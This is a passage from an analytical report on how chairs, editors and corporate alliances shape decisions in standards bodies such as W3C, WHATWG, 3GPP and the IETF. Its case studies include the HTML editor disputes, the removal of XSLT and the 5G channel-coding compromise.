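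The Council asked the staff to keep pressing ISO for free access, but in its reasons it did not directly address the point about losing leverage. Its recommendations are also not binding, according to W3C's template for Council reports. The Advisory Board, which was already planning a wider revision of the process, can adopt the proposed rule, weaken it or leave it out. If it adopts the rule, the objector will have improved the terms for later specifications, but Digital Credentials will still cite a document that its readers must pay for.

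## What chairs and editors decide on their own

Most decisions in a consortium never reach a vote, a formal objection or an appeal, so a chair or an editor can settle them through small choices. The table lists six such choices, with an example of each and the main limit on it.

| Choice | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda and its order | A 3GPP chair sends out a draft agenda at least 21 days before a meeting | The agenda should flag subjects that may need a vote |
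| Which contributions the group discusses | Some 3GPP chairs have put proposals from several companies first | A general duty to be impartial |
| How to word a question | A 3GPP chair words each yes-or-no question and decides which option comes first | The wording must be positive, and members can appeal against a ruling on a vote |
| When discussion ends | The chair of the W3C's HTML group could put a question and treat the matter as resolved | New information can reopen it |
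| What counts as consensus | An IETF chair declares rough consensus; a 3GPP chair may declare a working agreement | Appeals in the IETF, a challenge and a vote in 3GPP |
| How the draft expresses a decision | A W3C editor fills in details that the group did not decide | The chairs can have the text changed |

### Control of the agenda

Control of the agenda gives a chair power because meeting time is short. In Baron and colleagues' data, 3GPP working groups left 15% of contributions untreated. A chair who schedules a proposal near the end of the week can cause it to go untreated without ruling on it.

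RCR Wireless News' *Analyst Angle*, an article by the market research firm ABI Research, reports that some 3GPP chairs gave priority to contributions backed by several companies, which forced participants to work together. The article does not name the chairs or give their number. The practice is useful because companies that sign a joint proposal have already settled some of their differences, but it also delays consideration of good ideas from small firms with no partners.

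The practice may partly explain Gupta's finding that contributions with more signatories were more likely to be approved. If it was common in the years Gupta studied, some joint proposals succeeded and some single-company proposals failed because the group had time to discuss only the joint ones.

### Closing a discussion and writing it up

Under W3C's *HTML WG charter* (2007), the editor would normally make a proposal, members would refine it, and consensus would emerge with few formal decisions. If consensus did not emerge and the group needed a decision to make progress, the chair was to put a question to the group, record the decision and any objections, and consider the matter resolved until new information came up. A chair following this rule also has to judge whether a late argument contains new information or repeats an earlier one.

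The editor then turns the decision into text. W3C's guidance tells editors to write down whatever the group decides, even if they would prefer something else, but accepts that they will have some leeway where the group has decided nothing. For example, if a group agrees that a web page may ask for the user's location, the editor still has to specify what happens if the page asks twice, or if the user closes the window before answering. Members can object to the editor's answers, but only if they read the draft closely enough to notice them.

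### HTML and its editor

HTML, the language used to write web pages, shows how much authority an editor can have. In 2004 a group of browser makers set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) because they thought the W3C was working too slowly and disagreed with its plan to move HTML towards a stricter format called XHTML. Anyone could send comments to the WHATWG, but the editor, Ian Hickson, decided what went into the specification.

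Hickson answered to a small group of members. Thomas (2007), in *Corrections and clarifications to the WhatWG charter*, quoted the original charter, which made membership "by invitation only" and drew the members from browser manufacturers. Thomas pointed out that one member did not work for a browser maker, and that the wording seemed to exclude developers of accessibility aids. Hickson (2008), in *Administrivia*, wrote that the group existed to keep the editor from becoming "evil and biased somehow", and conceded that the group had no public accountability. Hickson added that all the group had done in the previous two years was agree to invite one new member, Anne van Kesteren.

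Hickson nevertheless found it strange that people saw the WHATWG as the commercial side of the dispute, since the W3C charged its members thousands of dollars while anyone could take part in the WHATWG. His point about participation is fair, but it does not address Thomas's concern about who could overrule the editor.

Around 2007 the two bodies began working on the same specification, with Hickson as editor of both versions. In the autumn of 2011, Hickson removed the "time" element, which marks dates in a form software can read, and added a more general "data" element. The chairs of the W3C group ruled that removing a feature at that stage required prior notice to members. In an order reproduced in *Well, It's about time* (2011), they gave Hickson until 8 November to undo the change and warned that W3C staff would otherwise do it. On 10 November Smith (2011), a W3C staff member, restored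 the earlier version.

The order did not bind the WHATWG. For a while, according to HTML5 Doctor's *time and data element*, the W3C text contained "time" and the WHATWG text contained "data". In *Ian Hickson responds over HTML5 getting 'time' element back*, Hickson told Creative Bloq that the complaint about overstepping was "just W3C bureaucracy" and argued that most people were not using the element as specified. "Time" later returned with more capabilities. Hickson may have been right about usage, but the chairs objected that members had no chance to discuss the element's removal.

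In 2012 the chairs and Hickson agreed to split the work and give the W3C version a different editor. In another *Administrivia* message, Hickson (2012) attributed the split to different goals. The W3C wanted a finished snapshot that had gone through its formal process, while the WHATWG wanted a text it could keep correcting as browsers changed. Hickson hoped that working separately would speed up the WHATWG's work again.

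### How the browser makers won

WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes the formal structure that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla gave the group in December 2017. That structure includes a patent policy and a Steering Group, whose members come only from organisations that develop major browser engines, the software that turns code into a visible page. The Steering Group can invite the maker of a new engine to join if the engine gains significant market share. Everyone else can still contribute without paying a fee.

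The following year, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, the same four companies stopped the W3C from completing DOM 4.1, although the consortium had hundreds of other members. DOM 4.1 was the W3C's version of the standard for how programs read and change a web page.

W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement in May 2019. W3C announced that it would stop publishing its own versions of HTML and DOM and instead take WHATWG snapshots through its approval process. If a disagreement persists, it goes to the Steering Group, then to W3C's Technical Architecture Group for review, and then to W3C's Director. If that fails and someone publishes a rival version, either side may end the agreement. In an update, W3C handed over several more specifications, including Web IDL, the notation other web standards use to describe their programming interfaces (W3C, 2021). W3C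 may decline to endorse a WHATWG text, but it now lists WHATWG's version as the current HTML standard on its own website.

### What a WHATWG editor can decide today

Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, only the editor, or a deputy the editor appoints, may change a standard's text. Editors must respond to substantive issues and deal with substantive objections before they add anything. A participant who is still dissatisfied can ask the editor to reconsider and then appeal to the Steering Group, which decides "in its sole discretion" and can override or remove the editor.

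While an appeal is open, the editor marks the disputed passage "Objection Pending". The passage stays out of the Review Draft, a snapshot the WHATWG publishes about every six months for companies to check for patents. An objector can thus temporarily keep text out of the patent commitments while it remains in the standard that developers read.

In practice, browser makers set the tighter limit. In *Working mode*, van Kesteren named the requirement for tests and implementer support as the biggest change since 2004. A new feature needs support from at least two implementers, though they need not commit to building it. When a contributor proposed a change to the DOM standard in July 2017, van Kesteren (2017) replied that it would need at least two interested implementers, "ideally committed". The editor decides whether there is enough support.

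Contributors without contacts at browser companies can find that support hard to get. WHATWG (2025) acknowledged that newcomers had trouble getting attention for their proposals and clear signals from implementers. It introduced an optional process, borrowed from the committee that defines JavaScript, that takes a feature through numbered stages. The stages make it easier to see how far a proposal has got, but it still needs support from the same companies.

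### Who gains when the editor answers to implementers

The removal of XSLT shows that browser makers' views prevail under these rules. XSLT is a language from 1999 that turns data files into readable pages, and browsers had supported its first version for more than two decades. On 1 August 2025 Mason Freed, a Google engineer, asked in the WHATWG's public issue tracker whether browsers should drop it. Many users objected, and the WHATWG locked the thread after it turned into personal attacks. Meyer explained in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) that someone from Mozilla had raised the idea in a meeting and that none of the browser makers was keen to maintain the code. Meyer also thought the process was opaque to most outsiders, who reasonably mistook a first step for a final decision.

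By October the removal was nearly settled. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) recorded support from the makers of the other two browser engines and opposition from web developers. The WHATWG had moved the removal to stage 3, which Freed took as a sign of broad agreement, but that agreement was among the companies that build browsers, since most developers who commented opposed the removal.

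Freed had a serious argument. Chrome's XSLT code was old and complex, nobody had maintained it for about six months of 2025, and attackers had recently exploited flaws in it. This put all Chrome users at risk for a feature that few websites used. Still, about 0.05% of page loads used XSLT's main programming interface, some 50 times the level at which Chrome normally considers removal safe.

Freed estimated that about a quarter of the sites using XSLT would visibly break without it, and that adding one line would repair 82% of those. That would leave roughly 4.5% of the sites using XSLT broken, assuming someone is there to add the line to the others. A reader of Meyer's post pointed out that people rarely file bug reports about pages written 20 years ago, so browser makers may never see evidence of the damage to abandoned sites.

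Chrome switched XSLT off on 17 November 2026, the date Freed had planned. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) found that nine of the 36 New Zealand sitemaps it could read now appear as raw code. A sitemap lists a site's pages for search engines, which can still read it, so the harm there is cosmetic. An editor also reviewed the notice in the DOM standard. In August van Kesteren (2026) questioned its label and asked why it did not use the same style of warning as the one in HTML.

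Browser makers gain the most from this arrangement, because the standard cannot require them to build or keep anything they have jointly rejected. Developers gain a text that matches what browsers do, and individuals can take part without paying the W3C's fees. Organisations with a lot at stake but no browser, such as publishers, public archives and makers of accessibility tools, lose influence. In the W3C they could file a formal objection and vote in an appeal to the members.

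That loss is smaller than it looks, because no vote of W3C members could have forced Google to maintain its XSLT code. But a membership body could have kept XSLT in the published standard, which would have given site owners something to cite against the browser makers, and it could have demanded concessions such as a longer transition.

### Who becomes a chair

A company that wants to influence a chair's choices could try to get one of its employees into the post. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, studied whether people become chairs because of who they are or whom they work for. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF up to 2019, covering 43,209 people, 1,286 of whom had served as chairs. The 3GPP count includes vice-chairs and the temporary convenors of new groups.

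Large companies hold far more of these posts than their attendance would suggest. The table covers 2014 to 2017. The top five companies by attendance across the two bodies are Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm.

| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of the top five companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Employees of the top 20 organisations | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
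| Average years since first meeting | 7.8 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 13.9 |

Chairs also had much more experience. 3GPP chairs had attended about twice as many meetings as other delegates and had invented more than three times as many recent patented technologies. IETF chairs had written an average of 12 published documents, compared with two for other participants. Employees of the top companies tend to have longer records too, so the raw shares could reflect good engineers' reputations, their employers' influence, or both.

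Baron and Kanevskaia therefore followed people who changed employers. If the same engineer is more likely to become a chair after moving to a top company, the company probably matters. But a company might also hire someone because it expects them to become a chair. To rule this out, the researchers looked separately at people whose employer changed through a merger, acquisition or spin-off, since companies don't arrange these deals to get one engineer a committee post.

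Baron and Kanevskaia found that working for a top-five company raised a person's chance of being appointed chair at the IETF. In a sample of 289 people affected by mergers and similar events, the increase was about 1.6 percentage points and only marginally significant. It was stronger in the larger sample of all job changes. They found no consistent effect at 3GPP, although its delegates formally represent companies and IETF participants speak for themselves. An IETF chair needs time that an employer usually pays for, and Area Directors appoint chairs without any rule on balancing interests. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's explicit balancing of interests may make it easier to choose people on merit, though the two bodies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

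Money may still matter in 3GPP despite this result, because a company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for a decade, which gives the engineer the experience that wins elections. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this experience from natural ability. A small firm may have an equally talented engineer who never attends often enough to become known.

Their study explains appointments but does not establish how much a chair's employer gains afterwards. To estimate that gain, researchers would have to compare the employer's proposals before and during the chair's term, and allow for the possibility that the company sought the post because it had more proposals to promote.

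### How 3GPP elects its leaders

3GPP elects the chairs and vice-chairs of its technical specification groups every two years, and working groups hold elections as terms expire. Each candidate needs a letter of support from the member company they represent. If several people stand, the group votes in secret. A candidate who gets 71% in the first round wins. If nobody does and there are only two candidates, the one with more votes in the second round wins. With three or more, the second round also requires 71%, and if nobody reaches it, the top two go to a final round decided by simple majority.

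An alliance with 60% of the votes can therefore elect a chair despite opposition from the other 40%, but it cannot pass a specification they oppose. The secret ballot also hides which companies supported the winner.

A chair normally serves at most two terms in a row, and may run for a third only if no rival has come forward by a deadline two to three weeks before the meeting. A chair who has reached the limit can still run for vice-chair, and a vice-chair can run for chair, so the same few people may lead a group for many years. If a chair takes a job with another company, the group must either agree by consensus to let them finish the term or hold a special election.

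The regional balance of leadership posts has become a political issue. Baron and Kanevskaia cite Senate testimony by Christopher Krebs, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who warned that representatives of Chinese companies in leadership posts at 3GPP and another body might favour their employers' technology. In Baron and Kanevskaia's data for 2014 to 2017, people living in China made up 19% of 3GPP attendees but 8% of its chairs, while people living in Europe made up 34% of attendees and 59% of chairs. These figures are based on where people lived, so a Huawei employee based in Germany would count as European.

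3GPP's older rules already discouraged a group from choosing leaders from the same partner body, but many companies based outside Europe join through ETSI, the European partner. Since 2025, each corporate group that puts up a candidate must declare a designation based on where its headquarters are. A company based outside Europe therefore no longer counts as European for this purpose just by joining through ETSI.

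The 2025 rules also limit how long one designation can dominate a working group, which has a chair and up to two vice-chairs:

- No more than two of the three leaders may share a designation.
- Two leaders may share one for at most four years in a row.
- After that, the group may have only one leader with that designation for the next four years.

All three limits lapse if no other candidate is available. The technical specification groups have a stricter rule, under which no two leaders should share a designation, a corporate group or an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) region. The ITU defines only three regions and these groups can have four leaders, so a group with all four cannot satisfy the rule if it is read literally.

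The limits concern geography more than commercial interests. Leaders from three network equipment makers, based in Sweden, China and the United States, would satisfy the working-group rules even if no leader came from an operator or chip maker.

### Impartiality in principle and in practice

3GPP requires chairs and vice-chairs to be impartial and to act in its interests. They must attend training on competition law, and every meeting opens with a reminder of the duty. A member who thinks a chair has broken it can have an objection recorded in the minutes and take the matter to the Project Co-ordination Group. Members can remove a chair by secret ballot if 30% of the membership list requests the ballot and 71% of the votes cast are for removal.

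Competition law provides an outside check. In *Hydrolevel*, the US Supreme Court in 1982 upheld the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' antitrust liability in a dispute involving the abuse of a committee chair's position. The company TruePosition later sued Ericsson over events that included a 3GPP chair's decisions. The governing bodies of 3GPP and ETSI had not found that those decisions broke their procedures. In 2014, two years after a court ruling in the TruePosition case, 3GPP added antitrust requirements to its rules on chairs, though its change history shows no link between the two.

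IETF participants have also challenged chairs' neutrality several times. According to Baron and Kanevskaia, neither the Steering Group nor the Internet Architecture Board found a conflict of interest arising from a chair's employer. This could mean that chairs behave well or that bias is hard to prove, since an appeals body sees the decision a chair made but seldom what the same chair would have done with a rival's proposal.

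The duty does least to prevent practices that formally treat everyone alike. A 3GPP chair who always puts joint proposals first applies one rule to every company. A chair from a large firm with many partners may sincerely consider this a fair way to save time, but it helps that firm more than a newcomer. The new limits on leaders would not change this, since a chair from any region could adopt the same practice.

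## Alliances between members

Companies often develop a joint proposal long before the meeting where a chair might give it priority. They look for co-signatories between meetings, often among partners they already know, and some settle their positions in organisations outside 3GPP. Several studies have measured whether such ties help a company get its proposals accepted or make it more likely to oppose other companies' proposals.

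### Collecting signatures

A company that wants a decision from a 3GPP group can submit a "way forward", a short paper on what the group should agree. 3GPP's (2016) list of contributions to a RAN1 meeting in Lisbon that October includes many of them. Ericsson, Intel and Qualcomm submitted one on the design of an error-correcting code, and a later version added MediaTek. Another, about the channel phones use to send control messages, had 12 signatories.

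Counting signatures can exaggerate support. Huawei usually signs with HiSilicon, its chip company, and ZTE often signs with ZTE Microelectronics. Anyone who uses signatures to measure support, as Gupta did, needs to count such related companies as one.

Looking for supporters may also improve a proposal. Leiponen (2005) suggests in *Clubs and Standards* that requiring four supporters for a work item probably weeds out ideas that would benefit only one company or could not work.

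### Industry alliances outside 3GPP

Some companies negotiate outside the consortium, in industry alliances where some of its members develop or promote a technology. Leiponen listed 35 wireless organisations that Motorola belonged to in 2002, including 3GPP itself and several of its partner bodies. Taking part in just one could cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff time.

An alliance lets a company build support for a proposal before the rest of 3GPP sees it. The company can help set the agenda while the alliance is still small, and work out compromises with its partners. 3GPP may then decide faster, and on a better proposal. But companies outside the alliance first see the proposal when it is well advanced and few others want to start again. The standards managers of a small supplier and a small operator told Leiponen that companies like theirs could not staff dozens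 of alliances. Because founders need customers and wider backing, they usually have to admit such companies eventually, but by then the founders have set the agenda and may have written rules that favour themselves.

Leiponen compared companies' alliance memberships in 2000 with their positions in 3GPP over the next two years. Members with more alliance ties to other members were more central among the supporters of work items, held more chairs' posts and got more change requests approved, even after Leiponen allowed for size, patents and industry. As Leiponen acknowledges, such a comparison cannot show that the alliances caused this influence. A company with excellent engineers may both join more alliances and write better proposals.

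Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, tried to get around this problem with two natural experiments, a merger of industry alliances and the entry of Asian firms. A company chooses which alliances to join, but a merger can give it partners it did not choose. In 2002, for example, the WAP Forum and a few other organisations became the Open Mobile Alliance, so members of one now shared an organisation with members of the others. If one of these companies then contributes more to 3GPP, its own ambition is a less likely explanation. New entrants also change whom existing members can meet.

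The 2006 working-paper version, *Competing through cooperation*, found that taking part in outside alliances significantly increased a company's contributions to new specifications. A company that had become central in the committees could then exert more influence through change requests. Partnerships with other 3GPP members might also have helped change requests succeed, but that result was more tentative.

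The two events are better evidence than a comparison of companies at one moment, but neither was random. Large companies may have promoted a merger because they already planned to work together. The outcomes are also weak evidence of who wins a distributional conflict, because a company can submit more without getting the design it wants, and most change requests in Baron and colleagues' data corrected errors.

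Industry alliances may also change what their members invent. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) studied 32 wireless alliances, using patent citations to trace whether members built on each other's work, and found that taking part influenced other members' innovation strategies. An alliance's proposal may therefore succeed in 3GPP because several companies have already developed products or patents around it, and not only because of lobbying or technical merit.

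### Returning to the same partners

In *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, Bar and Leiponen (2013) studied which work items companies chose to support, following 44 firms and 64 consecutive work items in 3GPP's radio access group from 2000 to 2003. Supporters of a work item share the drafting, which took about 13 months on average.

The study counts two firms as direct partners once they have supported the same work item, and a partner's partner as an indirect partner. InterDigital, Nokia, NTT DoCoMo, Siemens and Vodafone supported the first item, and Ericsson, NEC, Nokia and Siemens supported the second. If Motorola had also supported the second, it would have gained those four firms as direct partners. It would also have gained InterDigital, NTT DoCoMo and Vodafone as indirect partners, because they had already worked with Nokia and Siemens.

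Companies avoided unfamiliar partners but liked well-connected ones. Each new direct partner lowered the odds of joining by 77%, and each new indirect partner raised them by 17%. One new direct partner would therefore cut the average chance of joining from 12% to about 3%, and about nine new indirect partners would be needed to offset the drop. Bar and Leiponen explain the pattern by the effort of learning to work with a new company, which a well-connected newcomer can make worthwhile by giving access to information from many others.

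By these estimates, a company that joins 3GPP without connections is at a disadvantage, because it is unfamiliar to the other members and brings no indirect partners. Ericsson, Siemens and Nokia each supported more than 30 of the 64 work items, while 11 of the 44 firms supported only one. Each item a company supports makes it familiar to more members, which should make the next one easier.

Companies were more likely to support a work item when their patents covered different technical areas from those of the firm proposing it, although this result was significant in only three of the five versions of the analysis. Bar and Leiponen take it as a sign that companies look for complementary skills. Supporting work items is only one way to have influence. Qualcomm had declared more than 200 patents as potentially essential to the standard, but supported fewer items than the average firm in the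 sample.

Bar and Leiponen controlled for the lasting characteristics of each firm and the general appeal of each work item. They also checked their results using randomly generated committees, because companies decide whether to join partly based on who else is joining. The study's main weakness is that 3GPP's records include only work items that found enough supporters. A newcomer's failed attempt to find three partners is therefore missing from the data, so the study may understate how much connections matter. It also cannot show whether supporters got the design they wanted.

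### Partners and votes

A company's partnerships also affect how it votes on other companies' work. In *Do Ties Really Bind?*, Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2014) studied three subcommittees of INCITS, the US body from the OOXML dispute. These groups wrote standards for connecting disks and other devices to computers. The study covers 9,120 votes by 135 firms in 241 ballots between 1994 and 2008.

Ranganathan and Rosenkopf collected news of partnerships between the firms and sorted them into two networks. The knowledge network consisted of partnerships to develop new technology, such as one in which IBM, Siemens and Toshiba designed memory chips. The commercial network consisted of agreements to sell or combine existing products, such as one in which Seagate combined its disk drives with Adaptec's controllers in a kit for computer makers.

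Firms that were more central in the knowledge network opposed standards less. A one-unit rise in a firm's centrality in that network, about two standard deviations, lowered its odds of voting anything other than a plain yes by 41%. A one-unit rise in its centrality in the commercial network, about 1.3 standard deviations, raised those odds by 85%. Firms central in the commercial network but marginal in the knowledge network were about three times as likely to vote something other than a plain yes as firms in the opposite position.

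A company whose research others already build on can expect the standard to suit it. A company with many compatibility agreements has more to lose, because a common standard gives all its rivals the compatibility it had to negotiate. Such a company resembles the established firm in Simcoe and Watson's model that would rather have no standard. Under INCITS rules, a group had to address objections even after a proposal had won enough votes, so a company could delay the work by withholding its support.

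INCITS also forbade members to discuss how they would vote. If members obeyed, partners did not trade votes, and the voting pattern must have come from what each company stood to gain. This differs from 3GPP, where a company can persuade a partner to sign its paper.

The knowledge and commercial networks overlapped heavily, with a correlation of 0.84, which makes their effects hard to separate. However, the results held when Ranganathan and Rosenkopf measured the knowledge network by patent citations, which overlapped less with the commercial network. They also treated "yes with comments" as stronger opposition than abstaining, although such a vote may come from an engineer who has found an error. Ordering the votes differently did not change the findings. The evidence comes from one US body and one industry.

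*Competition–Cooperation Interplay during Multifirm Technology Coordination* (Rosenkopf, Ranganathan and Ghosh, 2018) examined the votes and the tone of messages of 115 firms in three subcommittees over 14 years. Among firms with similar technology, those in more competitive product markets wrote more positively and with more certainty about the emerging standard. Firms with a wider range of complementary products were less enthusiastic. Direct rivals may need a common standard more than a company that already sells most of the complementary products.

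The study also found that a subcommittee reached consensus more easily when its members differed more in their relationships and their experience of working in large groups. A few well-connected members may be able to organise an agreement, or the less connected ones may stop objecting, which Resnick would call capitulation. Votes and tone do not show which of these happened.

### How 5G ended up with two codes

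Wireless signals pick up errors on the way, so a transmitter uses a channel code, which adds extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. 4G used turbo codes for data. For 5G, the main challengers were LDPC codes, a well-tested family, and polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had introduced in a 2008 paper. Clarke reports in *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes* that Huawei saw the potential of polar codes in 2010.

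The choice had commercial consequences. In a rough patent search, ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* found LDPC patents spread evenly across the industry, while Huawei held about 23% of granted polar code patents. Qualcomm had the most pending polar code applications, so its patents gave it some interest in both outcomes.

Engineers disagreed about the technical merits too. Supporters of polar codes reported that these codes outperformed LDPC by up to one decibel on blocks of 80 to 1,000 bits, while all the codes performed similarly on large blocks. *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a paper from the British decoder company AccelerComm with six co-signatories including Ericsson and Sony, called polar codes immature because they needed a slower decoding method to correct errors well enough. It described LDPC and turbo codes as complementary, with LDPC better suited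 to high speeds and turbo codes to flexibility.

In Gothenburg in August 2016, RAN1 decided to choose the code for mobile broadband data at its October meeting in Lisbon. It also wanted members to agree on the observations behind the choice, which is close to Resnick's advice to examine reasons before counting supporters. In Lisbon, eight organisations, including AccelerComm, Ericsson and Orange, signed AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). They warned of a "significant risk" in implementing polar codes and reported concerns about a flexible version of LDPC. Ericsson also signed the LDPC design paper with Intel and Qualcomm at that meeting, so signing one paper did not tie a company to one group. Huawei and HiSilicon submitted their own paper on channel coding, and Samsung submitted another.

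Lenovo and many other Chinese and foreign companies supported LDPC in Gothenburg and Lisbon, according to an account by Lenovo vice-president Huang Ying in China Policy's *Global 5G standards*. Huang said the group accepted LDPC for large blocks of data but left small blocks unresolved. Huawei and Lenovo then discussed their differences before the November meeting in Reno, Nevada, where Lenovo supported polar codes. Huang was explaining why a Chinese company had first backed Huawei's rivals, and he insisted that the debate was mainly about technology and company interests, not national interests.

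The Reno meeting became a standoff on the evening of Friday 18 November. In the early hours of Saturday, the two sides agreed to use LDPC for user data and polar codes for the control channel, which manages how the data moves, according to WIRED's *Huawei, 5G, and the Man Who Conquered Noise* (2020). A delegate commenting under 3G4G's *5G New Radio (NR) Architecture Options* (2016) reported that the split applied both to and from the phone, and that some formal steps remained. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by analysts who attended, called the outcome "an agreement of sorts".

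According to WIRED, Huawei was ecstatic, and one observer saw the result as the first time a Chinese company had won a say in such an agreement. By June 2017, Qualcomm was demonstrating both LDPC and polar coding in Shanghai. 3GPP's 2022 report on the 5G radio design has separate sections for the two.

The bargain looks like the horse-trading that Resnick warns against, but it also answered some of the objections. Critics said that polar decoders were slow, which matters less for short control messages than for video, and supporters had claimed that polar codes had their largest advantage on small blocks. By giving polar codes the control channel, the group used them where the technical case for them was stronger. Keeping 4G's control-channel code would also have been reasonable, since the companies that wanted to keep it reported that it was best for blocks of 10 to 100 bits.

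### Dividing the work or leaving options

RAN1 settled its dispute by giving each technology its own task, and every phone has to support both. A group can also leave rival technologies in the standard as options for the same task and let manufacturers or operators choose.

The game from the first section, where the private benefit *b* was 2 and the coordination benefit *c* was 3, shows why division can appeal to both sides. Suppose the technology now has two equally valuable tasks, and using both designs lowers each firm's payoff by *d*.

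| Settlement | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology A for both tasks | 5 | 3 |
| Technology B for both tasks | 3 | 5 |
| A for one task, B for the other | 4 − *d* | 4 − *d* |
| Each firm uses its own, with no compatibility | 2 | 2 |

With division, each firm gets its private benefit on one task. A firm that expects to lose prefers this if *d* is less than 1. A coin toss would be better for both firms, though, giving each 4 on average without the extra cost. Companies may still prefer division because it removes the risk of losing everything, and because a delegate can more easily defend a partial win to an employer than a lost coin toss. The loser of a toss might also find new objections to the winning design.

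The split also burdened companies on neither side, because every phone maker had to implement both LDPC and polar codes, even if it owned no patents on either. AccelerComm pointed out in its paper that phones would still need turbo decoders to connect to 4G networks, so a phone that supports both generations needs hardware for all three types of code. The game leaves out these companies, though they also bear *d*.

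Options spread the costs differently, since a manufacturer need not build the one it doesn't want, but products may then not work together. In the late 1990s, the industry split over the radio system for 3G. 3GPP developed one system, and a separate organisation, 3GPP2, developed the other, which Qualcomm promoted. The International Telecommunication Union accepted both under a single label, IMT-2000. By the end of 2005, 131 operators had launched 3GPP2's system and 81 had launched 3GPP's, according to industry figures that Leiponen cites. Companies had avoided choosing between the systems, which left their customers with two kinds of network. Leiponen thought the split might matter less to users if someone developed technology to bridge the two networks.

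Options do less harm when the standard also has a common minimum. In the 6G bandwidth dispute, phones do not have to support the 400 MHz channel and can connect using a narrower one. A group can divide work between rival technologies only if it can find separate tasks for them. The TLS group could not, because hybrid and pure ML-KEM both do the job of agreeing on a key. Its members ended up with separate documents, and each server operator can choose.

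### Influence and technical quality

None of the studies described so far compares the design a group accepted with the one it rejected, so none can show that alliances helped an inferior proposal win. Ranganathan and Rosenkopf come closest to separating influence from quality. They compare votes on the same ballot, so a text's overall quality cannot explain why one company opposed it and another did not. But the same text may be technically worse for one company's products than for another's. Measuring this directly would have meant reading thousands of patents and meeting minutes, so they used each firm's attendance at the relevant working group and its related patents as rough substitutes. Firms that attended more were less likely to vote a plain yes, perhaps because they understood the problems better or had more at stake.

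Bar and Leiponen also account for the general appeal of a work item, but they explain who joins, which comes before any choice of design. Leiponen's work, by contrast, measures success within 3GPP but not the merit of what succeeded.

An older study, Weiss and Sirbu (1990), did try to account for technical merit. According to Leiponen (2005), it compared technologies that competed in standards committees and found that a technology was more likely to win if larger firms sponsored it and if its supporters submitted more written contributions. Technical superiority had no significant effect. However, companies may sponsor a technology because they think it is better. Coalition size would then partly reflect quality, and the study would understate how much quality mattered.

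A cleaner test would need an event that changes a proposal's supporters without changing the proposal, much as the missing names on IETF announcements changed what readers knew about a draft's author. The merger in Leiponen's study changed companies' partners in a similar way, but researchers would also have to follow particular proposals through the committee and judge the alternatives independently. An independent judge of the 5G proposals might well have chosen LDPC for data and polar codes for control on technical grounds. The judge might also have kept a single family of codes so that every phone needed one fewer decoder, which would have left one side with nothing.

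## Delay, blocking and leaving

Both sides in the 5G coding dispute compromised in a single night. A firm that would rather not compromise can delay the decision instead, because consensus rules let objectors hold it up. It can raise one technical question after another, each of which the group has to answer, and then use every level of appeal. According to a 2004 IETF document quoted in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009), the organisation has no effective way to stop one person from blocking progress while still hearing someone with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

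When a firm delays a standard, members who need it soon may accept the firm's design just to finish. If they don't, the firm can take its proposal to another organisation, or let the group publish a different design and refuse to implement it.

### Waiting until the other side gives up

Farrell and Simcoe (2012) model such a dispute as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side concedes. Two firms each propose a design, and each knows the quality of its own but not the other's. Both would rather have either design than no standard. They cannot compromise or pay each other, which is fairly realistic. Consortia discourage payments partly for fear of antitrust law and partly because members might submit weak proposals in the hope that a rival would pay them to withdraw.

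If the group adopts a design of quality *q*, the design's owner earns *W* × *q* and the other firm earns *L* × *q*, where *W* is larger than *L*. With the payoffs from the game in the first section, *W* is 5 and *L* is 3. Suppose Firm 1's design has quality 60 and Firm 2's has quality 80. Firm 1 earns 300 if it wins and 240 if it concedes, so it would hold out even if it knew that Firm 2's design was better. It would concede only to a design of quality above 100. In general, a firm that knew both qualities would concede only if its rival's design were more than *W*/*L* times as good as its own, here about 1.67 times.

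Since neither firm knows the quality of the other's design, each has to decide how long to wait. Conceding is worth the same to a firm whatever the quality of its own design, but winning is worth more to a firm with a good one. The firm with the better design therefore holds out longer, and the group adopts that design. But nobody earns anything from the standard while they wait, and the larger the gap between *W* and *L*, the more value the firms lose before one gives up. If there were no gap, they could tell each other which design was better.

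Whether the screening is worth the delay depends on how much the designs differ. The table shows the model's expected quality for the chosen design, minus the value lost to delay, when *W* = 5 and *L* = 3. In the first column, every quality from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the second, no design is below 50, and the chance of exceeding a given level is inversely proportional to the cube of that level, so only one design in eight is above 100.

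| Procedure | Quality anywhere from 0 to 100 | Quality at least 50, seldom above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at once | 50 | 75 |
| Wait until one firm gives up | 57 | 71 |
| Let the firms wait, then toss a coin at the best moment | 59 | 75 (toss at once) |
| Choose the better design at once, if anyone could identify it | 67 | 90 |

In the first column, waiting is better than an immediate coin toss because a toss could easily pick a very poor design. In the second column, most designs are similar, so the firms lose more by arguing than they gain from a better choice.

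The third row shows how much a neutral decider can add without knowing anything about the two designs. The decider should let the firms wait as long as the designs still in contention are on average more than *W*/*L* times as good as the weakest of them. In the first column, that point comes once any firm with a design below about 43 would have conceded, which leaves designs that average 71. Firms with weaker designs don't hold out for the toss, because they would rather adopt a rival's design of that average quality than win with their own.

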